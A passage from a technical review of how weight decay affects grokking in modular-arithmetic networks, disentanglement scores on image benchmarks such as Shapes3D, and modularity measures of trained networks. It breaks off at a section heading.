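By 2023, several researchers had explained grokking as the result of weight decay favouring a general solution over a memorized one. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method in a one-layer transformer and divided its training into three phases: memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Varma and colleagues proposed that, once the training set exceeds a critical size, the circuit for the general rule produces the same outputs with smaller weights than the memorizing circuit. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, reviews both accounts. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule don't grow with the number of examples. A squared-weight penalty favours storing six shared modules over ten separate tasks for a similar reason.

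*Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, argues that a network can fit its training data with weights of many overall sizes but generalizes only when that size is within a narrow range. On this account, a network that starts with large weights fits the data first, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into that range.

Newer work gives weight decay a more active role. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, study networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. Once such a network has fitted its examples, the penalty holds each component of its output slightly below the target. In a network with one hidden layer and a suitably scaled loss, the missing share is

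2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where Λ measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect that component. At λ = 0.01, the missing share is 2 per cent for a component with Λ = 1 but 17 per cent for one with Λ = 0.1. The components that the network represents worst therefore keep the largest relative errors. The theory assumes that these errors strengthen the features needed for addition, even though the network already classifies every training example correctly.

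This process is slow because its speed depends on weight decay. The predicted number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths, and a smaller grid of transformers gave the same result. But they point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing, so the timing doesn't prove that a network is learning new features.

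In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) provide more direct evidence by measuring hidden activity while the training loss barely moved. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and an optimizer whose steps have a fixed length. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, each network's training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while its accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to over 90 per cent. The share of the variation in hidden activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. A new output layer fitted to the training examples passed 90 per cent accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did, so the useful features were present well before they showed in the network's answers.

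### Why both too little and too much decay can fail

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, explain how weight decay can select the units that grow. When the weights are small, each frequency in a hidden unit develops almost independently. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weights contain equal amounts z of a frequency and their phases are aligned, the equation simplifies to

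dz/dt = Cz² − λz

The frequency grows only if z starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.01, so a starting value of 0.02 grows and one of 0.005 shrinks. A larger λ raises the threshold, and if the threshold is high enough, no frequency grows.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay by training a network with 2,000 hidden units on sums modulo 113, using an L2 penalty inside Adam. They replaced the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples with random numbers. Without decay, the network memorized all the training examples and failed on unseen sums. At a decay strength of λ = 0.0001, it solved nearly all the unseen sums but still memorized the random labels. At 0.0005 it solved the sums without memorizing the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed to converge.

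At λ = 0.0001, the network learned the rule and also stored the exceptions. This result fits poorly with a simple version of the older account, in which the rule replaces memorization. Only stronger decay removed the exceptions.

Ootani used repeated runs to measure how often a network generalizes at different strengths of weight decay. The network was a transformer with 11,856 weights, already trained on a little English text. It learned addition modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 possible sums, and a run counted as successful if its best accuracy on unseen sums reached 70 per cent. The last column gives a separate estimate, based on the paper's usual settings, of the fraction by which a weight with no gradient would shrink over 6,000 steps.

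| Weight decay λ | Successful runs | Mean best accuracy | Loss of an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% | nearly 100% |

The success rate rises and then collapses. At λ = 1.0, accuracy was below the 10 per cent expected from guessing a digit, so these networks had failed to learn the task.

The difference between 20 and 27 per cent is too small to be meaningful. The 27 per cent figure can't come from the ten runs Ootani reports at each setting, though it matches 81 successes in 300 runs from another experiment at the same λ. With a stricter threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, the order reverses, with 20 per cent of runs succeeding without decay and 17 per cent at 0.01. The rise at 0.1 and the collapse at 1.0 are much clearer.

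The experiment with 300 runs also shows why single runs are unreliable. Changing the number of processor threads affects only how sums are rounded, yet it changed the outcome of 49 runs. The overall success rate hardly changed.

The transformer memorized its examples only slightly before it generalized, so the experiment says more about whether networks generalize than about long delays. Manir and Rupa's sweep covers the delays. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network of fully connected layers, on sums modulo 97, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the full training set. The delay runs from 99 per cent accuracy on the training examples to 99 per cent on unseen sums:

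| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalized | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorized only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | failed to memorize |

As λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the delay falls almost in proportion to 1/λ, as Pracher and colleagues' theory predicts. Doubling λ again, to 0.002, stopped the network from fitting even its training examples. The theory also predicts an upper limit on λ. In its simplest version, with the other constants set to 1, the network eventually produces 98 per cent of a component's target strength at λ = 0.01, 82 per cent at 0.1 and only 17 per cent at 1.

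*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also reports no grokking without weight decay in networks that learn several arithmetic tasks at once. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, grokking took about 98,000 steps for two tasks and 152,000 for three. At λ = 0.2 to 0.3, it took roughly 28,000 to 45,000 steps.

### A 5,000-fold difference that is mostly bookkeeping

Manir and Rupa also trained a transformer with AdamW, and its delay was shortest at λ = 5.0. This is 5,000 times the best value for the MLP. They attribute the difference to the way AdamW scales gradients, but the two sets of runs differed in architecture and learning rate as well as optimizer.

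With the transformer's learning rate of 0.001, its best λ shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ = 0.005 per step. For the MLP, with a learning rate of 0.03, ηλ is 0.00003. The transformer's ηλ is therefore about 170 times the MLP's, whereas its λ is 5,000 times as large. The MLP's optimizer also used momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of a constant gradient by ten. Standard implementations apply momentum to the decay too, which reduces the ratio to about 17.

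Even that ratio depends on the best λ, which is uncertain. Manir and Rupa tried no value larger than 5.0, and their averages over three runs per setting were noisy. With five runs, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 5.0 and λ = 1.0. Using 1.0 as the best value lowers the ratio to about 3.

Wang and colleagues better isolate the effect of the optimizer by comparing Adam and AdamW in the same small network. To get similar results, AdamW needed a λ about 1,000 times as large as the one used for Adam with an L2 penalty. Adam rescales this penalty along with the gradient.

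### Structured solutions without decay

Weight decay isn't essential for grokking. In Ootani's experiment, a fifth of the runs without it generalized. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why other networks without weight decay don't get past memorization, and presents ways to make them generalize.

The usual classification loss uses the softmax function, which turns the network's output scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Once the network classifies all its examples correctly, it can keep lowering this loss without changing any answer by enlarging its scores, usually through larger weights. Eventually an example's correct score leads the others by so much that their exponentials are lost to rounding in the sum. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happens at a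 lead of about 17. The computed loss for that example is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer, so learning can stop before the network finds the general rule.

To prevent this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Their networks then grokked addition modulo 113 without weight decay, after training on 40 per cent of the sums. In another experiment, they kept the usual softmax but removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, and the networks generalized with almost no delay. On this account, weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the growth of the weights, which prevents the rounding failure.

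These results are also evidence against a universal limit on weight size. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of equal width all generalized when their typical weight had fallen to between 0.016 and 0.025, which fits *Omnigrok*. But in Prieto and colleagues' networks with the modified softmax, the weights grew substantially as the networks generalized.

Networks that grok without weight decay seem to learn a similar structure to those trained with it. Prieto and colleagues found that a few frequencies dominated the output weights of one such network, much as in earlier networks trained with decay. They call these results "very superficial", and their comparison doesn't cover the phases or how the frequencies combine.

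In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly energy was spread across the frequencies in its embedding weights, which represent the input numbers. The coefficient is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies hold nearly all the energy. It rose sharply during training at weight decay strengths of λ = 0, 0.1 and 1, and stronger decay generally led to higher final values. So energy can become concentrated without decay, but decay can increase the concentration. The paper doesn't report what share of the runs without decay generalized, which makes it hard to judge how reliably the structure leads to correct answers.

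Some networks generalize without the textbook structure. Ootani's small transformer, for example, didn't arrange its digits in a clean circle. Its outputs were more periodic when it generalized, but correct answers to a periodic task are periodic almost by definition.

### Compact solutions without separate modules

Weight decay therefore affects whether and when a network learns a compact solution, at least with standard training. But a compact solution isn't necessarily modular. In the Fourier solution, each hidden unit connects to nearly every input and output, whatever its frequency, so the wiring has no obvious groups.

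In the idealized network with squaring units and p = 23, the units of any single frequency can solve the whole task alone, because their contribution is always largest for the correct answer. Their signal can be very weak, falling to 0.5 per cent of its full strength when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The other frequencies make the answer more secure but don't handle a different sub-task, and removing all the units of any one frequency leaves every answer correct. The groups therefore resemble the two duplicate columns that both computed a + b more than they resemble separate modules.

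The individual units aren't disentangled either. If the factors are the two input numbers, x and y, each unit responds to both. A network with one hidden layer needs units that do this. If every unit responded to only one of the numbers, the score for each answer would be a function of x plus a function of y. The total score of the correct answers over all pairs would then equal the total score of the answers that are one too high, so the network couldn't get every sum right.

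Even the sum is mixed with other quantities in the hidden layer. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculate that in an ideal network of squaring units, only 40 per cent of the variation in hidden activity depends on the sum alone. The rest depends on x − y, 2x and 2y, and cancels only at the output.

A network can also become compact by leaving some of its parts unused. In Zhang and colleagues' 48-layer transformer, skipping the attention heads in the middle 16 layers after training had almost no effect on accuracy. The working part of the network became smaller, but this doesn't show that the remaining layers divided the calculation into sub-tasks.

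Ootani also studied a task with obvious sub-tasks, computing a·b + c·d modulo 10. With 160 training examples, a single transformer failed in all ten runs at both λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Ootani then trained one network to multiply and another to add, with 80 examples each, and chained them. The chain averaged 70 per cent accuracy at λ = 0.01 and 89 per cent at λ = 0.1.

The specialists had better coverage, because 80 examples cover most of the 100 possible multiplications or additions, while 160 examples cover only 1.6 per cent of the 10,000 combined questions. Teaching the single network to write out the two products before their sum didn't help. With 4,000 examples, a single network succeeded in all five runs, but we can't tell from its accuracy whether it multiplied and added in separate parts. Stronger decay made the chain of specialists more accurate, but Ootani had separated multiplication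 from addition before training.

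## Image benchmarks with known factors: does stronger regularization disentangle better?

Image datasets with known factors are a harder test than the arithmetic tasks, which involve two whole numbers and a rule. The network receives thousands of pixels and has to represent quantities, such as position and size, that can't be read from any single pixel.

### Images of every combination

The Shapes3D collection, which Whittington and colleagues used, shows one object in a simple room. As *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) explains, the scenes combine ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and 15 viewing angles. Each combination appears exactly once, which gives 480,000 images. Three harder collections follow the same plan. *L-VAE* (2025) describes their contents:

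| Collection | Content | Factors | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | an object in a simple room | 6 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | photographs of a real robot arm with an object | 7 | 460,800 |
| Falcor3D | a living room with changing light and camera position | 7 | 233,280 |
| Isaac3D | a computer-drawn robot arm in a kitchen | 9 | 737,280 |

Every combination of factor values occurs equally often, so the factors are independent, and the data include every combination of any two factors' extreme values. Under Dorrell and colleagues' theory, these data are favourable to disentangling.

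The usual network for these images is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from the code. Training uses only the images, and the experimenters then use the recorded factors to score the code.

### The InfoM score

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, introduced a score called InfoM, which refines the measure that Whittington and colleagues used. It starts from the normalized mutual information between factor i and code unit j:

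NMIᵢⱼ = (reduction in uncertainty about factor i from knowing unit j) / (total uncertainty about factor i)

This is 1 if the unit determines the factor and 0 if it reveals nothing about it. For each unit, InfoM takes the largest of these numbers as a share of their sum. It then averages the shares over all the active units and rescales the result. With n factors,

InfoM = (average over j of [maxᵢ NMIᵢⱼ / Σᵢ NMIᵢⱼ] − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

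Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first unit stores factor 1, and the second stores the sum of the two factors. The first unit's share is 1. The sum reveals both factors when it is 0 or 2, but half the time it is 1 and reveals neither. The second unit therefore has an NMI of 0.5 with each factor, and its share is 0.5. The average share is 0.75, so InfoM is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. InfoM would be 1 if each unit stored a different factor, and 0 if the units stored the sum and the difference.

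InfoM can be high even if the code leaves factors out. For example, it would be 1 if every unit stored only the object's colour. Hsu and colleagues therefore compared only autoencoders that reconstructed the images almost perfectly. They also reported InfoE, which measures how well a linear model can predict each factor from the whole code.

### Why the images don't determine the factors

Even unlimited images can't reveal the factors without further assumptions. Suppose two factors are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. We can convert each one to a normal (bell-curve) variable by matching percentiles, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. We can then rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which keeps them independent, and convert them back to percentiles.

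The two new numbers are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each depends on both factors. If the first factor changes from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.5, both new numbers change from 0.5 to 0.82. A decoder can reverse the conversion before drawing the image. It can therefore produce exactly the same images, equally often, from the new numbers, so the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

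*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many such conversions make every new number depend on every factor. The benchmark factors take only finitely many values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but a similar argument does. Each combination of factor values appears once in Shapes3D, so any reshuffling of the 480,000 combinations gives another set of six independent factors.

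This problem is more general than the tie between rotated linear networks, because it allows any encoder and decoder. Something about the network or its training must therefore favour the true factors. Weight decay could do so if scrambled factors require a more complicated decoder with larger weights.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods for disentangling images without labels. They trained each method at six regularization strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, on each of seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.

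All six methods use variational autoencoders. For every image, the encoder gives each code unit a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the unit's value at random from that range. The best-known method, the β-VAE, multiplies the following penalty on each unit by β:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A unit with those values for every image carries no information, so a larger β limits how much the code can hold. Some of the other methods penalize statistical dependence between units instead.

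The "regularization strength" in this study is the coefficient of a penalty on the latent code. Locatello and colleagues used the same architecture, optimizer and optimizer settings in every run, so their results don't show what weight decay does.

On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a good seed and a poor strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength. Google Research's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) says that the seed mattered more than the method and the strength. The averages support this for each factor separately, but not for the two combined.

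No rule for choosing the regularization strength worked across methods and datasets. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models for a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*. They found that as the β-VAE penalty grew stronger, the randomly drawn codes became less correlated but their means became more correlated. Researchers normally use the means as the representation, so the lower correlation among the drawn codes can be misleading.

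Noise can hide correlation. Suppose two units always have the same mean, either 0.1 or −0.1, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The means are perfectly correlated, but the sampled values have a correlation of only 0.01.

### Choosing a setting without labels

When the underlying factors are unknown, researchers can't directly measure how well a representation separates them. Locatello and colleagues found that quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, were poor guides to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and regularization strength on a dataset with known factors, then reusing that choice. It matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials when only the random seed changed, 59.3 per cent when the dataset changed, and 54.9 per cent when both the dataset and the disentanglement metric changed.

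*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) proposed a partial solution called unsupervised disentanglement ranking. It compares models trained from different seeds and favours those whose codes agree, because disentangled codes should match except for the order and sign of their units, while entangled codes can each mix the factors differently. In tests on 5,400 models and three datasets, it was often more accurate than rankings that used labels.

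*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) still calls model selection without labels "notoriously difficult", though it finds that the ranking it uses usually tracks recovery of the true concepts. Agreement between runs can't guarantee that a code is right, since an L1 penalty can make every run line up with the same mixed inputs.

### A code with ten values per unit

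Hsu and colleagues built their method from unusually high weight decay and a quantized code, in which each unit can take only ten values. The encoder produces a real number for each unit, and the network replaces it with the nearest value on that unit's own list. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient back as if the rounding hadn't happened. The values on the lists are also trained, and two small penalties keep them close to the encoder's outputs.

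Changing one value on a unit's list affects every image that uses that value. Hsu and colleagues expect this to encourage the decoder to give each value a consistent meaning, such as one wall colour. But the grid doesn't force the model to use a separate unit for each factor. The code has twice as many units as the data have factors, so Shapes3D gets 12 units and a trillion possible codes for 480,000 images, which leaves ample room for codes that mix factors. Weight decay is meant to favour the simplest decoder, which Hsu and colleagues conjecture will resemble the process that made the images.

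They trained with AdamW and a learning rate of η = 0.001, trying decay strengths of λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. For each collection they picked the best value from two runs, with the help of the recorded factors, and then made five new runs. The InfoM scores were:

| Collection | Plain autoencoder, tuned decay | Quantized code, no decay | Quantized code, tuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
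| MPI3D | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

On Shapes3D, a score of 0.41 means that a unit's main factor accounts for about half of its total NMI on average, and a score of 0.95 means that it accounts for 96 per cent. The average of 0.76 was also higher than the β-VAE's 0.59 and the 0.54 of Whittington and colleagues' nonnegative autoencoder.

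### What the decay contributed

Removing weight decay lowered InfoM on all four datasets by more than the uncertainty in the scores. InfoM fell by 0.26 on Shapes3D but only by 0.06 to 0.12 on the harder datasets. A separate disentanglement score based on decision trees also fell, from an average of 0.59 to 0.49.

Hsu and colleagues also tuned weight decay for the plain autoencoder, over λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but its average was only 0.40. The quantized code reached 0.63 without any decay, so most of the improvement over the plain autoencoder came with the quantized code. The comparison isn't quite even, because they tried λ = 1 for the quantized code but not for the plain autoencoder.

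Weight decay also helped the VQ-VAE, another discrete model, which splits its code into short vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry on a shared list of 512. Its average InfoM rose from 0.58 to 0.69. The gain was smaller in a generative adversarial network with the quantized code, where a generator makes images from random codes and an encoder recovers those codes. This model averaged 0.63 with decay and 0.61 without, and it scored slightly higher without decay on MPI3D and Falcor3D. Hsu and colleagues tuned it over smaller values of λ, up to 0.1, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

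An L1 penalty on the weights, with or without weight decay, brought little or no benefit. Applying weight decay only in the second half of training also helped little or not at all, which suggests that it has to act while the code is still forming. On Shapes3D, weight decay lowered reconstruction quality from 37.5 to 32.9 decibels, nearly tripling the squared error, although the images were still accurate enough to pass the filter.

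The ablation shows that decay matters in this model, but it doesn't establish that small weights are the reason. The model normalizes the outputs of all the encoder's convolutional layers and of the decoder's main layers. In such layers, decay mainly changes the effective learning rate, so training also proceeded very differently across the tested values of λ. At λ = 1 the weights approach equilibrium within about 500 steps, while at λ = 0.001 they don't reach it within the maximum of 200,000 training steps.

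Some parts of the network do depend on the size of their weights, including the fully connected layers on either side of the code and the connections through which the decoder adjusts the strength of its image features. In these parts, decay can limit how sharply the image responds to the code. The ablation can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the effective learning rate, because it has no control run that matches that rate.

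Hsu and colleagues say that beyond their intuitions, "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does". They propose examining how weight decay changes the arrangement of images in the code. They also worry that the method may suit the benchmarks too well, since the true factors are discrete, like the code. But the code and the factors don't need to match exactly, because the method can use several units for a factor with more than ten values, such as the robot arm's 40 horizontal positions.

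### Similar scores from more specific penalties

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) later matched these results with different assumptions. It kept a quantized code but fixed the list of values, and added one penalty on dependence between units and another on interactions in the decoder. The interaction penalty is large when changing one unit alters another unit's effect on the image, for example when changing the unit for wall colour also changes what the unit for object size does.

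The network could reduce an earlier version of this penalty just by enlarging the code, so Hsu and colleagues divided out the scale. Their average InfoM was 0.78, and removing any of the three components made the model worse. Weight decay isn't one of the three, so the network can reach a similar score with penalties that target the separation of factors more directly.

*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) changed the form of the code instead. Its network represents an image as a sum of paired vectors, where one vector in each pair marks a slot and the other gives its value. Across four datasets, it had the best average on five of six metrics, beating the next-best model by roughly 5 to 10 per cent on the main ones. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) found that its quantized model separated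 the factors of Shapes3D and Isaac3D well but still had difficulty separating those of MPI3D.

### A decoder that preserves distances

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) provides a theory of what a plain autoencoder can recover. It distinguishes codes that are consistent between runs from codes that are correct. Its main assumption is that the decoder roughly preserves distances. In the ideal case, a small change to the code changes the image by an amount that depends only on the size of the change, not on its direction or starting point.

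Suppose two autoencoders trained from different initial weights produce the same reconstructions. We can then map each code in the first to the code in the second that decodes to the same image. If both decoders preserve distances, so does this map, which means the two autoencoders' codes can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift.

Real decoders preserve distances only approximately. If a decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two codes match, after the best rotation, reflection and shift, to within

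ε = c Δ √(2L + L²)

where c and Δ don't depend on the decoder. The bound loosens quickly. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1 per cent and 0.46 for one of 10 per cent.

Codes can match each other without recovering the true factors. To show that they do recover them, up to a rotation, the theory needs perfect reconstruction, and the process that makes the images must also roughly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that slides across a black frame. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so position satisfies the condition. If the square's size also varies, the condition holds only approximately, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one.

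The assumption rules out the percentile conversion that scrambled two uniform factors. That conversion stretches some regions more than others, so if the original process preserves distances, a decoder that reverses the conversion can't preserve them. But a rotation does preserve distances, so the theorem still allows the factors to be rotated, as does the tie in linear networks.

### Independent component analysis chooses the rotation

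Independent component analysis (ICA) can find the rotation if the factors are independent and don't follow bell curves. Mixtures of independent factors tend to be closer to a bell curve than the factors themselves, so ICA searches for the rotation whose outputs are least bell-shaped.

Excess kurtosis is one measure of the difference from a bell curve. It is 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for a uniform factor. Mixing two uniform factors equally gives −0.6, so a search for the most extreme value recovers the unmixed factors. If the factors followed bell curves, every rotation would score equally well. Even when the method works, it can't determine the factors' order or sign, such as whether position should run from left to right or from right to left.

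This approach gets its information from the shape of the data, as the activity penalty did in the nonnegative autoencoder, but ICA works on the finished code and doesn't affect training.

Nelson and colleagues followed Hsu and colleagues' protocol with plain autoencoders, varied only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the codes. The main results for InfoM are:

| Collection | Plain autoencoder | After ICA |
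|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 |

An invertible linear map can't add information to a code or change how well a linear model can decode it. The large gain on Shapes3D therefore shows that the plain autoencoder already had much of the structure, spread over several units. The average of 0.65 is above the β-VAE's 0.59 and close to the quantized code's 0.63 without weight decay, but below its 0.76 with weight decay.

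The averages are over only three runs per collection, and the standard errors after ICA range from 0.02 on Shapes3D to 0.17 on Isaac3D. On MPI3D, ICA made almost no difference. This is consistent with the theory if the photographs don't preserve distances between factor values well enough or the network reconstructs them imperfectly. Locatello and colleagues noted that the objects in these photographs are small and that their shapes are sometimes hard to distinguish in the reconstructions.

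The choice of rotation also mattered on real data. Nelson and colleagues used the code of OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells, to predict whether an experimenter had disabled a particular gene. They tested each classifier on batches of cells it hadn't seen in training. For all six genes, the predictions were better after ICA than with either the original code or a random rotation of the same rescaled code, so the benefit didn't come from the rescaling alone.

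### How well these results isolate weight decay

Nelson and colleagues' benchmark experiment comes closest to testing weight decay by itself, the only setting they varied. But they used the recorded factors to choose the best λ for each collection and report only the scores at that λ, so the results can't show whether InfoM rises steadily with λ, peaks somewhere or hardly changes. The results also don't show how well ICA would do on an autoencoder trained without decay, so the improvement from 0.39 to 0.65 measures the effect of the rotation, not of the decay.

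The theory requires a decoder that preserves distances, and Nelson and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that weight decay produces one. The linear copying network supports this claim, since its solutions with the smallest L2 penalty are rotations and reflections, which preserve distances. The benchmark scores are consistent with weight decay removing the distortions and ICA then choosing the rotation.

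For deep networks the link is less certain. Research on three mechanisms of weight decay found that decay can make image classifiers less sensitive to their inputs, and it can do the same for a decoder. But lower sensitivity only limits how much the decoder stretches distances, and the theorem also requires a limit on how much it shrinks them. A decoder that ignored one direction of the code could have low sensitivity and still fail this condition completely.

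Nelson and colleagues inspected their trained decoders and found that the code directions the decoders used had effects of similar size on the image, as the theory requires. They suggest that high weight decay was the likely cause, but they don't report the same measurement at lower values of λ.

To test the theorem directly, they trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and controlled how much the networks could distort distances. The layers' weight matrices preserved distances exactly, and between the layers were leaky ReLUs with a slope of α for negative values. At α = 1 the network is linear and preserves distances. At α = 0.5, three layers could distort them by a factor of up to 8. As α approached 1, the two networks' codes matched more closely once rotated into the best alignment, even though the reconstructions got worse. This supports the theorem's claim about distances,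 but the experiment didn't vary weight decay.

A more direct test would be to train the same autoencoder at several values of λ, including zero, and measure how much the decoder distorts distances, as well as InfoM before and after ICA. If the theory is right about decay, a larger λ should reduce the distortion and raise InfoM after ICA, until reconstruction suffers. InfoM before ICA could stay low at every λ.

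## Measurements on ordinary trained networks

Unlike the image benchmarks, ordinary photographs and web text come with no record of the factors behind them, so nobody can check whether a network trained on them has found the right ones. Researchers instead measure weaker properties, such as whether the connections form groups, whether some units behave alike, or how easily a weighted sum of hidden activations can recover a category.

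If an experimenter changes only λ and one of these scores reliably changes, λ caused the change, but the experiment doesn't show how. λ affects the effective learning rate, the fit to the training data and the spread of weight sizes, and any of these can change a score without making the network's structure match its task more closely. Comparisons between finished models from different developers show even less, because they usually differ in much more than their weight decay.

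### Groups in the connections

The LessWrong post that set out the connection-cost argument relied on measurements from *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. In that paper, Filan and colleagues treat the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link and use an algorithm to divide the units into 12 groups. They score the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σₖ (strength of the links that leave group k) / (total strength of all links at the units of group k)

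A lower n-cut means clearer groups. When the four-unit chain A–B–C–D is divided in the middle, each group has a total link strength of 3 and one link of strength 1 to the other group, so the n-cut is 2/3. Weakening the middle link to 0.2 lowers the n-cut to 0.18. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside it, which here falls from 33 to 9 per cent.

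Some groups appear by chance, especially when a network has a few strong weights and many weak ones. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and measured the n-cut again. If the original network has a lower n-cut than every shuffled version, the arrangement of its weights contributes to the grouping as well as their sizes.

They trained the networks with Adam and used only one L2 penalty strength, 0.00005. After measuring each network, they gradually pruned up to 90 per cent of its weights while training continued, then measured it again. The table gives the average n-cut over five runs and, in brackets, the number of runs that beat all 50 shuffles. The CNNs are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. VGG is a larger one. The polynomial task was to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers.

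| Network and task | Pruned | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | no | 10.02 (5) | 9.64 (1) |
| MLP, handwritten digits | yes | 8.88 (5) | 8.34 (3) |
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | no | 10.69 (0) | 8.05 (5) |
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | yes | 10.46 (0) | 10.75 (0) |
| VGG, small photographs | no | 8.19 (0) | 8.55 (0) |
| VGG, small photographs | yes | 8.13 (0) | 8.70 (0) |
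| MLP, polynomials | no | 9.81 (5) | 8.12 (5) |
| MLP, polynomials | yes | 8.01 (5) | 8.44 (5) |

The L2 penalty lowered the n-cut in four of the eight comparisons and raised it in the other four. In the unpruned MLPs trained on digits, it reduced the share of link strength that left a typical group from 84 to 80 per cent. But only one of those five networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, and the average n-cut was lower for the shuffled weights (9.39) than for the real ones (9.64). The penalty had made the weights more uneven in size, which was enough on its own to lower the n-cut.

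The penalty looked more useful in the unpruned small CNNs and polynomial networks, but pruning reversed both results. The penalty also roughly tripled the test error on the polynomials. Results on clothing images followed the same pattern as those on digits.

After pruning, MLPs trained on digits with an L1 penalty had an n-cut of 10.06, while shuffled versions of their weights averaged 2.72, so the trained networks were far less grouped than random arrangements of the same weights.

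The paper describes the effects of both penalties as "irregular", and its data don't support the common claim that L2 regularization raises modularity. The experiments used only one penalty strength, so they can't show whether more decay would have helped. The measurements also exclude runs in which an L2 penalty produced a near-zero n-cut because a few small groups had become disconnected from the rest of the network. In those cases, the experimenters retrained until the score was clearly above zero.

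Dropout had a more consistent effect in MLPs. With dropout and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 8.35, compared with 9.25 for their shuffles. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had found the same benefit and noted that one might expect the opposite, since dropout encourages units to rely on many inputs. It also described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Of ten pruned networks trained on simplified photographs without dropout, only one was more grouped than all its shuffles, and five were less grouped than all of theirs.

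### Groups without parts to find

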